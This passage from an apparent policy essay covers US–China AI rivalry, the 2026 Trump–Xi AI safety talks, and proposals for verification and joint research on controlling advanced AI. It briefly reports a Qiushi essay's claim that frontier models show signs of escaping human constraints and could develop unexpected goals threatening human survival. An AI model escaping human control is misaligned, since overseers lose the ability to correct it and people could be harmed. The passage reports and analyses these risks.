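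AI that improves itself could change this. If a slightly better system builds the next one faster, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to prevent that, though they acknowledge that self-improvement is the strongest argument for a lasting lead. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work AI does for its developers. Nobody can settle this question yet, and much of the disagreement about racing depends on it.

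Critics also complain that talk of a race could start one, because each government sees the other's spending as a threat and responds to it. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her and others that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible harm that Washington rarely considers.

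### Talking to Beijing about AI risk

Biden's officials held one round of formal talks with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Trump's second term, talking to China about AI at first looked politically toxic. When Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a 2026 event on Capitol Hill to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

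Trump changed course faster than his party did. He and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Less usefully, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described their differences, but Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent, back from the meeting, said they also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. jacquesthibs notes that China's own account of the meeting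 is short and adds little.

On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on governing AI that raised some of the same dangers as American warnings about the technology. Chinese officials had dismissed those warnings as "fearmongering" two months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The essay said there were signs that the most advanced models were already escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay did not call for anyone to slow down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

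The essay's proposals were much milder than its warnings. It suggested building trust through uncontroversial subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, before tackling harder ones. A joint flood-warning system might improve relations, but it would not help either government judge whether the other's newest model was safe. The essay also blamed "individual countries" for repeated export controls and said these had made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Beijing may therefore ask for chips in return for cooperation, which few members of Congress in either party would accept.

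Rendall and colleagues suggest more direct steps. Their most practical proposal is research on controlling advanced AI, which the United States and China could do together, or separately and share the results. Neither government wants the other to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each gains if the other uses its safety methods. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want Chinese experts included in the international groups that already work on AI safety.

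Hawks have reasons to doubt cooperation with China on AI safety. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking Xi's 2015 promise to Barack Obama on commercial hacking. Shared safety research could also reveal something about how American models work. That objection is weaker for methods that developers already publish, and some of the risk is worth taking if a Chinese laboratory would otherwise never see the methods.

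An agreement to limit the most powerful models would be much harder, because each government would want to know what the other was training. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so counting chips would be one way to check. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could help Washington find American chips in China, but would not cover Huawei's chips. Beijing has no similar way to inspect data centres in Texas.
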